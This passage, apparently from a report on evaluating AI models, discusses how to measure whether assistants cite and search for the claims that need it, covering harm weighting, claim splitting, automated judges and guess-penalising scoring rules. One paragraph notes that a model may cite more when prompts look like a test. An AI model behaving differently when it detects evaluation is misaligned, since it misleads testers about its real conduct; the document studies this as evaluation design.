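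To compare how well A and B choose which claims to cite, the tester can remove B's citations at random until 50 remain. B would then cover about 10.6 of the errors (19 × 50/90), compared with A's 14. This is a little unfair to B, which might have chosen better if it had known it could cite only 50 claims. Wu and colleagues set a limit on searches and kept only the model's first searches up to that limit, which makes the result depend on the order of the questions. Giving both assistants the same limit in their instructions would be fairer, if they follow it.

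B may still be the better product if links cost readers little. Comparing assistants at equal volume measures only how well they choose.

Accounting for harm can reverse a ranking. Suppose 4 of the 20 errors are serious, and assistant C also backs 50 claims. The table uses the losses from the earlier decision rule, which are 5 for an ordinary error and 100 for a serious one.

| | Ordinary errors backed (of 16) | Serious errors backed (of 4) | Share of errors backed | Share of harm backed |
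|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 13 | 1 | 70% | 34% |
| Assistant C | 7 | 4 | 55% | 91% |

A wins if all errors count equally, but C leads once a serious error counts for more than twice as much as an ordinary one, so the exact weights hardly matter. But C's harm-weighted score depends heavily on four claims, and missing one of them would have lowered it from 91 to 70 percent. The tester should therefore include far more questions about doses and accusations than people normally ask.

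*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes factuality scores that give important claims more weight. However, a claim can be important to an answer and still do little harm if it's wrong. The teacher asked for basics about Paraguay, so the capital is important, but an error about it would hardly hurt her.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Grading the finished answer instead of the model's memory can lead a tester to the opposite conclusion about the same assistant. Suppose A had 14 of its 50 backed claims wrong from memory, and its searches corrected 12. The finished answers then contain 2 errors among the 50 backed claims and 6 among the 50 bare ones. A seems to have backed mostly safe claims, when it actually backed the risky ones and corrected most of their errors.

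How the tester splits sentences into claims also changes the score. If a program splits "The capital of Paraguay is Asunción" into three claims, including that Paraguay is a country and has a capital, it adds two that nobody would get wrong or cite. Fifty such additions would raise A's restraint from 44 out of 80 to 94 out of 130, and its balanced score from 0.625 to about 0.71, even though its answers hadn't changed.

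Splitting too little also causes problems, because a sentence can be partly right. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting improved automatic fact-checking by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific claims, but by only 0.2 points on claims that were already simple. It also warns that common methods often split too finely and lose qualifications, so a claim that something "may" be true becomes a claim that it is true. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested a prompt that guards against this by requiring every name, number, date and qualifier in the original to appear in one of the pieces, and by forbidding the program to add or drop information. The tester should use the same splitting method for every assistant, then try a second method to see whether the ranking changes.

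The answers used for grading can be wrong too. One of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions relied on a statement that a television series premiered on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", but that date was a Tuesday. A mistake like that is easy to find once someone looks. Mistakes are harder to find when the model, the web and the tester all share them, as they would have shared mistakes about the safety of X-rays in 1928.

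In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own life, which he knows at first hand, so he didn't have to rely on the web. Few subjects allow this, but a tester could do something similar on a small scale by asking a town clerk for the founding year or a pharmacist about the dose.

A model may cite more when its prompts look like a test, as a long run of tidy factual questions does. A developer who wants good results has a reason to train for such tests. Using real users' messages makes this problem less likely. The tester can also compare the assistant's citation rate in the test with its rate on similar messages in ordinary use.

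Unnoticed differences in instructions can have a similar effect. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to tell all five models to search only for current information or obscure facts, but when they checked their code, they found that GPT-5 mini had never received the instruction.

### Problems with automated judges

Few testers can afford to have people check thousands of claims, so most use another model as a judge. The choice of judge can change the results a lot. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that judges with similar overall accuracy made different kinds of mistakes, and that they overestimated the share of unsupported claims on some datasets and underestimated it on others.

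For example, suppose 20 percent of an assistant's claims lack support. One judge catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 30 percent of the supported claims. A second judge catches 70 percent and wrongly flags only 10 percent. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80 percent, but the first flags 42 percent of all claims as unsupported and the second flags 22 percent.

A judge that does well on one kind of text may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) found that strong automatic scorers did no better than chance on some sets of questions. Claude Opus 4.8 never did that badly as a judge, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15 percent of items. The paper concludes that such a judge "relocates rather than removes the validation burden", since somebody still has to check the judge.

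Agreement among several judges doesn't establish that they are right. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. In one pair, the claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. A council of six models labeled whether each source was relevant and supported its claim, so the comparison mainly measures how well the judges agree with other models. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that averaging judges who disagree still leaves no true answer to compare them with, and recommends checking them against examples with known labels.

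The main risk in this test is that the judge searches the web and finds the same page the assistant used. If that page gives the wrong founding year, the judge will mark the claim as correct. If the model also learned the year from that page, the judge will mark its guesses as correct too, and the claim will seem safe to state from memory. The judge should instead use records that the tester chose in advance.

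The tester should also remove all citations before a judge decides whether a claim is true, because Khurana and colleagues found that models judge the same claim differently when it comes with a citation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting AI systems to cite a website, recommends some further safeguards:

- use a judge from a different family of models than the one that wrote the answers;
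- hide which version of the system produced each answer, and shuffle the order;
- have people check a sample of each kind of claim, and report both kinds of mistake;
- keep at least one measure that needs no judge, such as whether the answer contains a particular link.

The share of claims with a link is one such measure, and testers need it anyway to compare assistants that link equally often.

### Making guesses cost something

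Scoring rules matter beyond the test, because developers choose the versions of a model that score well. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined rewarded guessing, because they gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

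*t*/(1 − *t*) points.

A model that is right with probability *c* can expect *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70 percent sure expects −0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 version.)

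The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. In the 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5 mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini scores −4.8.

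One simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer twice and decline if its answers disagree. In one test, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But with a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models tested scored below zero without the method and would have done better to decline every question.

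Stating the penalty in the question makes the test fair, but people don't do this when they ask an assistant something. The teacher won't mention that a wrong dose loses 99 points. Kalai and colleagues accept that unstated penalties are closer to real use, so a tester might run the test with and without the stated penalty to see whether the assistant recognises high stakes without being told.

### Adding evidence to the score

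Kalai and colleagues' rule covers answering and declining, but not backing a claim. It is easy to extend. Let *L* be the penalty for a false claim, *r* the probability that the claim is right after the assistant has looked for evidence, and *k* the cost of backing it, in points. The expected scores are:

- assert: *c* − (1 − *c*)*L*
- back: *r* − (1 − *r*)*L* − *k*
- abstain: 0

An assistant scores higher by backing a claim than by asserting it when (1 + *L*)(*r* − *c*) > *k*. This is the earlier decision rule with 1 + *L* in place of *L*, because a corrected claim also earns a point. The table uses invented probabilities, a penalty (*L*) of 3 points and a deduction (*k*) of 0.2 points for backing a claim.

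| Claim | *c* | *r* | Assert | Back | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Paraguay | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0 | assert |
| Founding year, good records online | 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | back |
| Founding year, poor records online | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | abstain |

A penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer would suit the paracetamol limit better. A model that is 99 percent sure of the limit would then score zero on average by asserting it. If checking makes the model 99.9 percent sure, backing the claim with evidence is worth about 0.7 points.

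A tester can also account for readers' doubts by adding a bonus for backing true claims that the annotators doubted. With these numbers, the bonus has to exceed 0.2 points, or the assistant will score better by asserting the claim without evidence.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives models a similar choice. It tells the model how likely it is to be right with and without looking something up, and reduces the reward for every step the model takes. If each step cuts the reward by a tenth and a search would make the model 95 percent sure, it should answer from memory only if it is more than 85.5 percent sure. But a wrong answer is penalized no more than a missing one, so the model has no reason to decline to answer.

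### The nearest existing tests

Several recent tests measure part of what the proposed test needs. "Choice to search" means the researchers let the model decide whether to search and recorded its decision.

| Test | What it scores | Error risk from memory | Choice to search | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | whole answers | yes | yes | no |
| Pathirage and Srijomkwan | multiple-choice questions | yes | yes | no |
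| Xie and colleagues | short questions, half unanswerable | yes | yes | no |
| Amani and colleagues | whole answers and claims | whole answers only | yes | yes |
| Kalai and colleagues (2026) | short questions | yes | no | no |
| Xu and colleagues | statements | no | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | clinical claims | no | no | yes |

Wu and colleagues' comparison of never searching, always searching and letting the model decide comes closest to testing whether a model searches at the right times. But it gives each answer a single score, so an answer with five safe claims and one dangerous one looks fairly safe.

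Pathirage and Srijomkwan's two scores resemble the two halves of the balanced score. On questions about the latest news, a model gains a point for searching and answering correctly, and usually loses one for not searching. On textbook questions, it gains a point for answering correctly from memory and loses one for searching or declining. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.72 on news and 0.79 on textbook questions, while Mistral Small averaged −0.51 and 0.80.

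The textbook scores partly reflect a judge's opinion of the reasons the models gave for their answers. Without the judge, both models scored at least 0.98. Nearly all the questions were also either very easy or impossible to answer from memory, but assistants have the most trouble with claims in between, such as founding years.

Xie and colleagues also measure the computation used per correct response, counting each search as 500 tokens. When they let o4-mini make more searches, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven, but the computation per correct response kept rising. Their measure doesn't include the attention a reader spends looking through the links.

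*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gives research assistants the same search tools and hides papers published after a fixed date, so one assistant can't win just because it has a better search engine or was tested later. The other papers mostly don't address this problem. A tester could do the same with a saved copy of the web, but would no longer be testing the product as people use it.

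None of the tests in the table has people label how doubtful and how harmful each claim is, and then checks whether the assistant backed the claims that needed it. Measuring the error risk of 100 claims, with ten guesses each, would need only 1,000 short answers per model. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their main experiment, which used four models and more than 4,000 questions. The human labels would cost more than measuring the error risk, but annotators could label each claim once and reuse the labels for every assistant that makes it.
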